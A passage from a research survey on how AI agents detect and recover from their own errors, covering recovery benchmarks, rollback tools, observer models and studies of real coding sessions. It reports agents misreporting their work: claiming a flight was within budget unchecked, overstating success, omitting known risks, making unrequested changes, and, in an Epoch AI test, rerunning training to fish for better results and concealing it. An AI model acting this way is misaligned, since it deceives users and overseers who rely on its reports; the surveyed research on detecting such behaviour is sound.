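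A stricter rule, requiring the agent to explain the error and get the customer's agreement before fixing it, would change the results much more. In the three-run comparison, GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries when it was given the error's location would fall from 32 of 54 to two, because it usually made the fix first and reported it afterwards. When it was given a plan, which told it to ask, its complete recoveries would fall only from 44 to 43.

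Asking first gives the customer more control but takes longer. GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries on τ²-bench took a median of 15 model calls with a plan and 11 without one. For an error like the roaming one, where the fix only restores the customer's own settings, it seems reasonable to fix it and tell the customer afterwards. If the fix could cause new harm, asking first would be safer.

### Undone fixes and the price of a recovery

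Agents sometimes undid a correct fix later in the run. Among runs with a plan in which an agent had corrected the error, this happened in 13 of 84 on BFCL, four of 58 on τ²-bench and one of 26 on AppWorld. Open-weight models made ten of the 13 BFCL reversals, each after actions that the user had not requested. Even when the harness had made the correction before the agent started, agents undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A check immediately after the repair would have missed all of these reversals.

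The researchers divided all the model calls in a set of runs by the number of complete recoveries, so that failed attempts count too. With a plan, on the τ²-bench and BFCL checkpoints with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol made 21 calls per complete recovery, Gemma-4-31B made 27 and Llama-3.3-70B made 415. GPT-6.1-sol and Llama each made a little over 400 calls in total, but GPT-6.1-sol completed 20 recoveries and Llama completed one.

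These figures leave out the work of writing the plan. Someone has to notice that there is an error, locate it and work out how to undo it before an agent can be given a plan. In SecondChance, the researchers did all of that. The simulated customer's replies don't measure a real person's time either.

### Desktop agents that take over their own errors

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used errors that agents had made themselves, but on a desktop computer and without a customer. The agents work with screenshots, a mouse, a keyboard and a command line. The team built 2,250 starting points, 0 to 25 steps after the error, from 619 failed runs by six agents. They scored whether the agent noticed the error, how much of the task it completed, and whether at least one of three runs finished it.

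No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any of these distances, and none finished more than 25.5% of the tasks in three tries. The agents included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, so poor recovery isn't limited to small models.

A revised version of the paper adds hints like those in SecondChance, with each agent continuing its own failed runs. The three strongest agents recovered in 18.0% of cases unaided, 24.3% with notice of the error and 36.8% with its location. The three weaker agents rarely recovered even with the location. This matches SecondChance, where only GPT-6.1-sol made much use of a location. The results suggest that strong agents often fail to recover because they can't find the error.

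Finding the error was usually not enough for agents to recover from it. When an error had spread from one application to another, agents went back to the application where it began in 33% of runs without help and in 93% when told where the error was. Even when told, they recovered in only 9% of these runs.

The distance from the error also mattered. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. When they took over 25 steps after the error, they could no longer see the screenshot that showed it, and without hints none of the six agents recovered. Later steps had also built on the error by then, so the missing screenshot may not be the only cause. The median error became visible 17 steps after it happened, so many errors stay hidden for almost 25 steps.

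Training helped somewhat. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on about 8,600 examples that ran from a real error to a successful repair, and the share of errors it noticed rose from 19.9% to 35.2%.

### Failures that come from outside

In other tests, researchers cause the failure and tell the agent about it. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 questions and a library of 4,450 functions for looking up the answers. They disabled the first suitable function an agent tried, and an error message told it to use another. There was always another way to find the answer, and agents were scored only on their final answer.

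Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71.4% to 41.1%, and GPT-4o from 60.5% to 38.4%. The agents had nothing to detect or undo, so they lacked only a backup plan. In 53% to 66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in their search results. When one model, Qwen 2.5, had only the three functions it needed, disabling one of them hardly hurt its performance. These models are old, and the test measures how well agents search a large library more than how well they repair damage.

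An error message can also mislead. Suppose that an agent renews a subscription for $1,200 and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout, tries again and charges the customer twice. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, created failures like this in 12 test workflows, such as payments and database changes. They paired every run with an identical one without the fault, so that they could leave out tasks that the agent couldn't do anyway:

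recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeed ÷ pairs in which the fault-free run succeeds.

Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of the fault-free runs and recovered in 46.7% of the pairs that counted. A recovery had to achieve the goal without duplicate effects, such as a second charge. With a simple rule of retrying after any error, 53.3% of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate. Under the same rule, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in only 21.1% of the pairs that counted. The rule was part of the set-up, so the duplicates don't show what the models would have decided for themselves.

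Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, another commercial model, together recovered 78% of the time with simple retries if the fault occurred before the action took effect, when retrying is safe. They recovered 21% of the time if it occurred after the action but before the confirmation.

The most effective remedy was a unique key that Sah and colleagues attached to each request, so that a server could recognize a repeat and ignore it. Where a server supported the keys, the agent could retry blindly without charging the customer twice, so the remedy did not depend on the model's judgment. It raised the two models' recovery rate to 97% when all of the servers supported it, but only to 33% when a few did.

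## Waiting for an agent to recover or stepping in

Researchers already know that something has gone wrong when they do a controlled restart. In an ordinary run, however, the agent may fix its error two steps later, so interrupting it may waste effort or disrupt the repair. Waiting may let the damage grow. Whether to step in depends on how often and how quickly agents recover without help, and on how much an interruption helps.

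### A departure city in the address bar

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 recorded trajectories with 1,403 errors, to measure how agents recover without help. In one trajectory, an agent is searching for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA" there. It recognizes the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens Delta's site to resume the search. ReInBench separately marks when the error begins, when the agent recognizes it and when the agent recovers.

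Recovery here means that the particular obstacle is gone, even if the agent never finishes the task. The agent doesn't have to recognize the error, and in 172 of the 725 recoveries it showed no sign of having done so. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages even after finding that only one product fits the budget, then pick that one.

The definition of an error is broad, covering misread instructions, wrong tool calls, unsupported assumptions and repeated actions that make no progress. Many of these only waste time, but every error in SecondChance had changed some data. Agents without help corrected only 2% of these mistakes.

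The counting rules also favour recovery. If an agent fixes an error and then makes it again, that counts as a new error, while a series of failed repairs counts as one error. An agent that makes and fixes the same error five times therefore adds five recoveries, but an agent that tries and fails five times to fix one error adds only one unrecovered error.

Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole trajectory again. The researchers could still have overlooked errors that both models missed, and these are probably the silent errors that agents miss too.

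Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 in Web tasks (32.8%). This gap may not be due to the Web tasks themselves, because the Web trajectories come from a different model and harness. They also lack the original screenshots, which makes a recovery harder to confirm.

The median recovery came two steps after the error began in desktop tasks and three steps after in Web tasks, although the slowest took 78 steps in desktop tasks and 48 in Web tasks. Agents that recognized an error typically did so after about one step, but the time they took to correct it after that varied much more.

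These medians leave out the errors that agents never fixed. At least half of the desktop recoveries came within two steps, which means agents had fixed at least 27% of all desktop errors by then. They later fixed at most about 38% of the remaining errors. An error that is still unfixed after two steps is therefore much more likely to last than a new one.

The errors in CUA-Recovery stayed hidden for much longer, but they came only from failed runs, not from runs where the agent fixed its error and finished the task.

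### Fewer errors or more repairs

ReInBench counts errors as well as recoveries, so it can separate two things that first-pass accuracy mixes together. The last column follows from the other figures:

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
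| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of them, so it left a third as many unrepaired. Kimi K2.5 repaired a slightly smaller share than Sonnet 4.5 but made fewer errors. On the tasks where all three models made errors, the recovery rates were 43.8%, 64.4% and 52.7%, so Sonnet 4.5's advantage over its predecessor does not come from easier tasks. By late 2026, all four models were well behind the best ones.

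Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. A single remaining error seems to do about as much harm as several. But agents are probably more likely both to recover and to succeed on easy tasks, so these figures don't show how much the repairs themselves contributed.

Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from a recovery. After an agent recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. A simpler explanation is that some types of error are easy to fix every time. The study would have to compare these agents with agents encountering the same type of error for the first time to show learning.

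The evidence on speed has a similar problem. For errors of the same type, 79.4% of later recoveries took no more steps than the earlier one, but that figure includes ties, which are common when a typical recovery takes two steps.

### Predicting which errors will last

If most errors that agents can fix disappear quickly, help should go to the errors that last. ReCoF, a method from the same team, tries to identify these as they occur. It receives the task and up to five steps of the trajectory, ending with the error. Classifiers trained on past errors with known outcomes use the text and screenshots to estimate whether the error will last. A language model reads the same steps and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A formula then combines the classifiers' estimates, weighting each classifier according to the verdict.

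The team tested ReCoF on 238 errors from desktop tasks. Its Macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to errors that last and errors that don't, was 73% to 74% for each of the three agent models. The published rates imply that it predicted the outcome correctly for roughly 75% of the errors. The language model alone was correct for 71%, and always predicting recovery would have been correct for 61%.

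ReCoF would have called for help on about 65 of the 94 errors that lasted and about 30 of the 144 that agents fixed themselves. That is useful but not precise, and its lead over the language model was about ten errors. In the test, ReCoF was given the step that contained the error, so in real use someone else would have to notice the error first. Nobody carried out the interventions, so it is unknown whether help would have fixed the errors that ReCoF flagged.

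### Training a small model to recover

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) found much less unaided recovery in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On BFCL and τ²-bench, two tool-use tests that SecondChance also drew on, 83.7% of its trajectories contained at least one error. The model later corrected 18.74% of its erroneous steps, and corrected every error in only 14.19% of the trajectories that had any.

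The measure is stricter than ReInBench's. The language model that judged the trajectories counted a recovery only if the agent took remedial action and the record showed that it worked. An error that went away as the agent carried on would not count as a recovery. The judge also counted each erroneous step separately, so an agent that repeats a bad call five times has five errors to correct. The gap between 19% and 55% therefore reflects differences in the definitions as well as in the models.

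The ReflectPO training method gives a small model examples of recovery. The model attempts each task several times, and software looks for attempts that begin identically but end with different scores, or an attempt that gets stuck in a loop. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider. The small model then resumes from a saved state with the hint, and training rewards it if the new ending scores higher than the original. In one case, a hint to return to unfinished product reviews raised the score from 0.75 to 0.92. The training update leaves out the hint so the model learns to recover without it.

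Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced Qwen3-8B's errors but hardly changed its recovery rate. ReflectPO reduced errors further and raised the share of corrected steps by 2.49 percentage points over ordinary training. The model's overall score on the two tests rose from 39.6 to 41.3 with ordinary training and to 45.4 with ReflectPO. The gain in recovery is small, so much of the improvement may come from making fewer errors.

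The paper's main example also shows that an agent can correct a mistake without telling the user about it. A user asks for a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 RMB. The agent converts the amount to dollars, but in the same step it sets the limit to $20,000. In its reasoning, it notices the mistake. It then changes the limit to $2,857.14 and tells the user that it has set the limit successfully.

That did no apparent harm, but the next request went worse. The user wanted a flight for at most $2,500. The agent booked one without seeing the price, noted in its reasoning that it couldn't confirm the price, and then told the user it was within the limit.

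### An observer for coding agents

Meta has tried to take some of this work off both the agent and the user. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a program that watches the company's coding agents and sends them corrections. The team first read hundreds of trajectories that engineers had marked with "Dislike" and sorted the problems into three categories. They then used language models to look for the same problems in about 42,800 trajectories from five weeks of normal use:

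| Category | What the agent does | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | Doesn't follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Specification drift | Makes changes nobody requested | 6.6% |
| Reasoning problems | Repeats actions in a loop | 5.2% |
| Tool call failures | Keeps calling tools wrongly or ignores their errors | 14.0% |

At least one problem appeared in 29.2% of trajectories. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% against 18.7%) but got into loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

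Wink's observer is a language model that reads the trajectory every few steps while the agent keeps working. If it finds a problem, the harness inserts guidance into the agent's conversation. In one case, an engineer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began collecting the code changes by hand. The observer named the tool and the right setting, and the agent then used it. The engineer can't see these messages, so Wink detects problems and does part of the repair without telling the user.

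The agent recovered in 90.9% of the 5,194 trajectories where Wink intervened once, and in 79.1% of those where it intervened several times. A language model judged whether the agent had stopped misbehaving and made clear progress in the next 15 steps, so an agent could count as recovered without finishing the task or undoing its changes. In a hand check of a few dozen trajectories, about one in seven of the model's "recovered" labels was wrong.

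The bigger problem is that the 90.9% has no comparison group. Some agents would have recovered without guidance, and the paper reports that it sometimes arrived after the agent had already recovered. Trajectories that needed only one intervention were also likely easier.

Two controlled comparisons show smaller effects. In the first, the observer found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and 15.1% when it also sent guidance. In the second, a 15-day live test, Wink ran on half of the traffic. It reduced failed tool calls from 5.29% to 5.07% of all calls, text processed per session by 5.3%, and interventions by engineers by 4.2%. Interventions are the best measure of the burden on people, and they fell by less than a 90% success rate would suggest. The reported results don't show whether the resulting code was better.

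In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Wink's method outside Meta with Qwen3.5-9B, another small model. The method raised scores on an online-shopping test and on AppWorld, but lowered them on software repair and on a set of Web tasks. Their own system, Sentry, raised scores on all four. It stores a lesson after each verified recovery and shows the agent a few matching lessons only when a similar failure occurs.

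To measure what would have happened without help, they also ran the agent once with guidance and once without from each of 200 points where Sentry intervened. Guidance helped overall, raising the recovery rate from 33.5% to 60.5%, though a third of the agents didn't need it. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and lower in 25.

### When an interruption does harm

An accurate warning system can still do more harm than good. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required combining several facts, these interventions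 reduced the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%.

The trade-off in Zhang's formula for revised answers also applies to whole runs. If *p* is the share of runs that fail without help, *r* the share of those that an intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins, intervening raises the success rate only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot with simulated household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time, and interventions rescued 12% of its failing runs but ruined 56% of its successful ones. These rates give a threshold of 82%, so intervening should have helped a little. In the full test, the best method raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

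On the questions, all the observed harm came from interruptions at the very start, when the agent already had the right answer and then abandoned it. Even a perfect predictor that interrupted only failing runs would have added 4 to 8 points. Both interventions were crude, though, and Sentry's results suggest that specific guidance given at the right moment does less harm.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, similarly distinguish detecting that something is wrong from predicting that a particular response will help. They gave agents outdated or incomplete information in household tasks, then continued each run twice from the same point, once with a fresh look at the surroundings and once without. They used these pairs to train a program to trigger a fresh look only when it was likely to help. The program raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, or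 nine more successes in 300 runs, and did not intervene in any error-free runs.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the benefit of waiting. In ReInBench's desktop tasks, about 45% of errors lasted. If help fixes a share *r* of those errors and disrupts a share *d* of the recoveries that would have happened anyway, immediate help does more good than harm only when *d* is below about 0.8*r*. After two steps without recovery, at least 62% of the remaining errors will last, and the limit on *d* roughly doubles to about 1.65*r*.

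This calculation leaves out what the agent does during those two steps. A few more letters typed in an address bar do no harm, but an agent that is sending payments could send two more. It makes sense to wait when the next actions are harmless or easy to undo, and to stop the agent before it acts when they are not.

### Returning to a checkpoint

Software can also make waiting less risky by making more actions reversible. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace each time the agent calls its model. If the agent decides that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The harness restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note, and the agent tries again from there.

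The team built a test, MettleBench, with 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checks in order. When an agent submits its work, it learns only the first requirement that it has failed. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| After a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes | 78.0 | 43.1 |
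| Continue, with a safety monitor that can block any action | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8 | 51.2 |

The safety monitor cut GPT-5.4's success rate almost in half by blocking actions, which is a reason to be cautious about heavy intervention. Rewinding did best with both models, although with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over restarting could be due to chance.

One task shows why rewinding helps. An agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and build a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. The paper compares three runs, all with GPT-5.4 mini. In the run where the agent could only continue, it used the wrong setting for the catalogue program, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. The agent later made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. In the run with restarts, each restart brought back the originals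 but erased the agent's finished repairs, and 26 restarts did not produce a complete solution. In the run with AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake as in the first run, but it went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs and met all ten requirements.

To test recovery more directly, the team took 50 runs in which the agent had failed the same requirement five times in a row and continued identical copies of each with and without the ability to rewind. Agents that could rewind completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for those that could not.

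All three parts of the method matter. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2% without the note, and to 43.9% when the harness restored the conversation but not the files. Both rates are lower than the rate with no rewinding. Without the note, an agent can repeat its mistake, and if the files aren't restored, they no longer match the agent's record of its work. The note also addresses a problem Wang and colleagues found in their failed runs, where a restored agent would often have followed the same faulty plan again.

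Rewinding may help less outside MettleBench, because the team designed that test around work in which a wrong step can destroy something needed later. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing test, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, or about four more tasks out of 89. In both tests, a program notified the agent that its work had failed, so the results don't show whether AgentRewind can deal with errors that nobody reports.

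Rewinding the agent also restores only files in the workspace. It does not undo messages, payments or changes on outside services. If the shop's customer database ran on another server, rewinding would not bring back the stranger's address, and the restored conversation would no longer show that the agent had overwritten it unless the note recorded this.

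## Who fixed the agent's mistakes in 20,574 coding sessions

In the tests of rewinding, a program told the agent that its work had failed, but in everyday programming the developer often does this. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched the logs of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents for mistakes that developers had objected to. Of the repairs visible in the logs, the agent made 91% after an objection and only 3% without one. The 3% is a poor measure of how often agents correct themselves, because the study mostly counts mistakes that they had not corrected in time.

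### How the study found mistakes

The sessions come from 1,639 public software projects. Of these sessions, 14,789 come from SpecStory, a tool that saves developers' chats with coding agents, and date from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 come from an early release of SWE-chat, a Stanford University collection of logs that developers agreed to share. In 12,231 sessions, the agent worked inside a code editor such as Cursor. In the rest, developers used a command-line tool, mostly Claude Code.

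GPT-5.4 read each session and listed episodes in which the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. An episode was supposed to count only if the developer's later messages showed it, for example through a correction or a complaint. This first pass produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. GPT-5.4 had flagged behaviour that didn't bother the developer, or had recorded a step as skipped when the log didn't show the agent's edits. In a second pass, it rejected every record that the quoted evidence didn't support, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

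GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode by kind, cause, damage and resolution. An episode can be of more than one kind, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | In code editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
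| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Gave a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

In an episode of the most common kind, a developer wanted a minimal change to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. In an episode of the second kind, a developer asked the agent to split a list into pages. The agent made the list load more items as the user scrolled and called that pagination, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page.

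In one example of the third kind, a developer asked an agent to check item by item whether task 211 was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. In the next message, the developer reported that adding an IP address failed because the database had no column for it.

### Who made the repairs

Only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%, have a visible resolution. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

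| Who resolved the episode | Episodes | Share of visible resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after pushback | 1,376 | 91.49% |
| The developer | 83 | 5.52% |
| The agent, unprompted | 45 | 2.99% |
| No visible resolution | 14,614 | – |

Some of the 14,614 mistakes in the last row may have been fixed. Developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes, and someone whose program now works may move on to the next request without saying so.

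The 45 unprompted corrections are a weak basis for any estimate. GPT-5.4's label for who made the repair matched the experts' label in 88% of a sample of 34 resolved episodes. At that error rate, about 180 of the 1,504 labels would be wrong, four times the number of unprompted corrections. The finding that a large majority of repairs came after pushback is much more reliable, and it held up when Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the whole analysis on 500 sessions.

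The main problem is the definition of an episode, which requires the developer to object. A more accurate labeller would not solve this. If an agent breaks a test, sees the failure and fixes it before replying, the developer has nothing to object to, so the study doesn't count the mistake. The second pass rejected about 5,300 records because their evidence showed no objection from the developer. Some of those may have been real mistakes that the agent later fixed or that nobody noticed. A strict reading of the definition would exclude nearly all unprompted corrections. The 45 in the study probably include broken instructions that the second pass accepted without an objection.

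Suppose that agents make 100 mistakes and fix 55 of them while working, and that developers notice and complain about 30 of the remaining 45. The study could find at most those 30, and it would classify none of them as self-corrected, although the agents had fixed 55 others. Duan and colleagues measured a similar self-correction rate, 54.8%, in desktop tasks, but they counted errors whether or not anyone had objected, so their figure doesn't conflict with the 2.99% here.

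The label "after pushback" also covers very different amounts of work by the developer. In one session, an agent deploying code joined two commands with "&&", which that version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, doesn't accept. The developer passed the error message on to the agent, which ran the commands one at a time. The study counts this as a repair after pushback, but PowerShell had detected the error and the developer only relayed the message. If the agent had received the message directly, it could have fixed the command without help, and the study would have had no episode to count.

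Malformed commands often produce such messages and have the highest rate of unprompted correction, at 20.21%. That percentage fits 19 of 94 resolved episodes, which would be about two fifths of all unprompted corrections in the study. The number is small, but the pattern agrees with the tests in which agents caught announced errors more often than silent ones.

Silent repairs by developers are missing too. A developer who deletes the agent's code and writes the function by hand leaves no trace in the chat, so 5.52% is probably too low. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) captures some of this work because its logs link each session to the code the developer finally saved. In the September 2026 version, which has almost 18,000 sessions, 59.4% of agent-written code survived into the saved code. Agents rewrote 8.1% themselves, and developers deleted 29.8%. The researchers checked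 100 of these deletions and found that in 92 of them the code had not come back in any form.

Survival is an imperfect measure of code quality, since developers may delete a working feature or a temporary script. Code survived more often (65.0%) in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of it, but developers may have checked that code less carefully. Still, developers discard far more of the agents' work than the 83 recorded takeovers suggest. The overall survival rate has risen since April, when it was 44.3%. This may be partly because agents improved, but the collection also grew from 205 projects to 707.

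The 91.49% figure does support a common division of labour, in which the developer notices the mistake and the agent corrects it. People in conversation often do the same, as when the man's companion repeated "Wait-er?" and left him to supply "Waitress". But the companion could hear the wrong word, while a developer often has to run the program to find the mistake.

### What the mistakes cost and how they are changing

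According to GPT-5.4's labels, the developer lost only effort and trust in 90.50% of the episodes. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

Effort and damage are hard to tell apart. The scrolling list, for example, counts as effort only, although the agent had put the wrong design into the code and someone had to rework it. GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample of 100, and Claude Opus 4.8 separated effort from damage differently. It is more certain that lasting damage is rare, since hard-to-reverse cases stayed below 2% with both models.

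Tang and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the agents are safe, because developers were watching and stopped many mistakes from spreading. Command-line agents tend to get larger tasks with less supervision. When they damaged something, the damage went beyond the code they were working on in about 41% of cases, affecting the rest of the project, the computer's set-up or outside systems such as a live website, compared with about 16% for agents in code editors.

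Mistakes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted trend implies about 12 fewer episodes per 100 developer messages by the end of the period. Some of this fall may come from a change in how people used agents. Command-line sessions, which were concentrated in the later months, had about 5 episodes per 100 messages, compared with 13 in code editors.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar improvement among the company's own staff using its agent Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

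As the total fell, broken instructions and false reports each made up a growing share of it. The growth in the share of broken instructions is statistically significant in both code editors and command-line tools, while the growth for false reports is significant only when the two are combined. False reports are more common on the command line, so the move to command-line tools could explain much of the growth in their share. Because the total fell, developers may not be receiving more false reports per message than before.

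### False reports of success

False reports matter even if they are not becoming more frequent, because they make other mistakes harder to notice. When a test fails, the failure message shows the agent the error. If the agent then reports success, the error is hidden from the developer, who has to find it independently. If the agent never ran the test, its claim that the code works removes the developer's main reason to run it.

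Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give an example from SWE-chat in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. A user reported that a program was failing because some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before the program needs them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after that. The code split the instructions for creating the tables into chunks and threw away any chunk that began with a comment, and every chunk did. The agent had changed the code, but the user's restart was the first real test of whether the change worked.

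The team took cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled as false reports and kept those in which the agent admitted the problem after the user challenged it. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated success, for example by declaring a feature complete when the record didn't establish that. The others misreported what the agent had observed, cited evidence that didn't support the claim, or explained a technical problem wrongly. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages after the challenge. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions.

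Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports to find out how common such claims are when nobody has complained. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. A long report counted even if it had only one such claim, so this doesn't mean that 37% of tasks failed.

*SWE-chat* cites a stricter analysis by the research organization Transluce, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which found that agents oversold their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The studies count different things, and the 37% figure is probably closer to how often a careful reader would find something to correct.

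Agents also leave information out of their reports. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, had agents repair bugs in 37 tasks and wrote 4,799 questions about the work, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. A language model that read only the agents' reports scored 52.0% on these questions. With the full record, it scored 92.7%. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they had the information but hadn't passed it on.

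In one case, an agent working on the web framework Django found that its fix could crash sites with certain custom user accounts. If someone changed their password and then opened the site on another device, the site could crash instead of logging them out. The agent's progress reports didn't explain this. A developer could have learned about it by asking, but would have needed a reason to ask.

Many of the 4,799 questions concern details that a developer may not need, but the gap was still about 36 points on questions that two language models both rated as relevant to supervision. It was 35 points at the end of the 30 tasks in which the repair had passed hidden tests. Adding a brief mention to a report left the score unchanged, while adding the supporting evidence raised it by 19 points compared with the mention alone.

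The same problem affects research, where a wrong result can be harder to spot than a broken website. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a better method for training language models. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that both models repeated almost identical training runs to let random variation make a method look better than it was. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models also overstated how new their methods were. The researchers had to check every result, which took away much of the benefit of delegating the work.

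Other software could do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector used only the record up to the report, so the evidence against most false claims must already have been there when the agent made them. The test reports came from the same collection the team had studied to design the detector, so it may do less well on reports from elsewhere.

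### Objections and new requests

The wider SWE-chat figures suggest that developers object much more often than Tang and colleagues found in command-line sessions, where there were only about 5 episodes per 100 messages. In SWE-chat's sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. One episode can include several objections, but that alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

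Much of the rest comes from what counts as pushback. Baumann and colleagues use three categories:

- **Failure reports**, such as "this still doesn't work"
- **Rejections**, such as "undo that"
- **Corrections**, which include pointing out a mistake but also adding missing context or changing the requirements

A user who writes "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as pushing back, even if the agent did exactly what the user asked. Ordinary next steps such as "now add a login page" don't count. The small model that labelled the prompts was also instructed to lean towards pushback when it saw words such as "wrong" or "undo", and it agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 prompts. So 50.2% measures how often users redirect the agent, and the rate at which they object to actual errors must be lower. The figure from Tang and colleagues probably understates that rate, because they deliberately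 dropped uncertain cases.

Users interrupt for similarly mixed reasons. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. They changed the requirements in 5%, and in 14% they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) separates the two kinds of message more carefully. Its system uses a recorded session to work out what the user wanted and what prompted each request. A request for a test may depend only on the feature being finished, so it would come up with any agent, while an objection to saving the code too early depends on the agent having done so. A simulated user can then work with a new agent and object only if the original reason applies again.

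The team replayed 89 sessions, once with an agent that had instructions to repeat the actions the real user had objected to, and once with an agent that had instructions to avoid them. (They ran each version twice.) The score for a replay was

share of goals met × (*n*_real + 1) ÷ (*n*_sim + 1),

where *n*_real and *n*_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the real user sent five and the simulated user needs eleven, the score is halved. The agent that avoided the actions did better in 52 tasks and worse in 23, so at least some of the users' work was avoidable. But the score combines success with the number of messages and doesn't show how many objections disappeared. The simulated users also asked for extra work that the real users had never requested in about half of the replays.

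### How often agents ask first

An agent can avoid some of these corrections by asking before it acts. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

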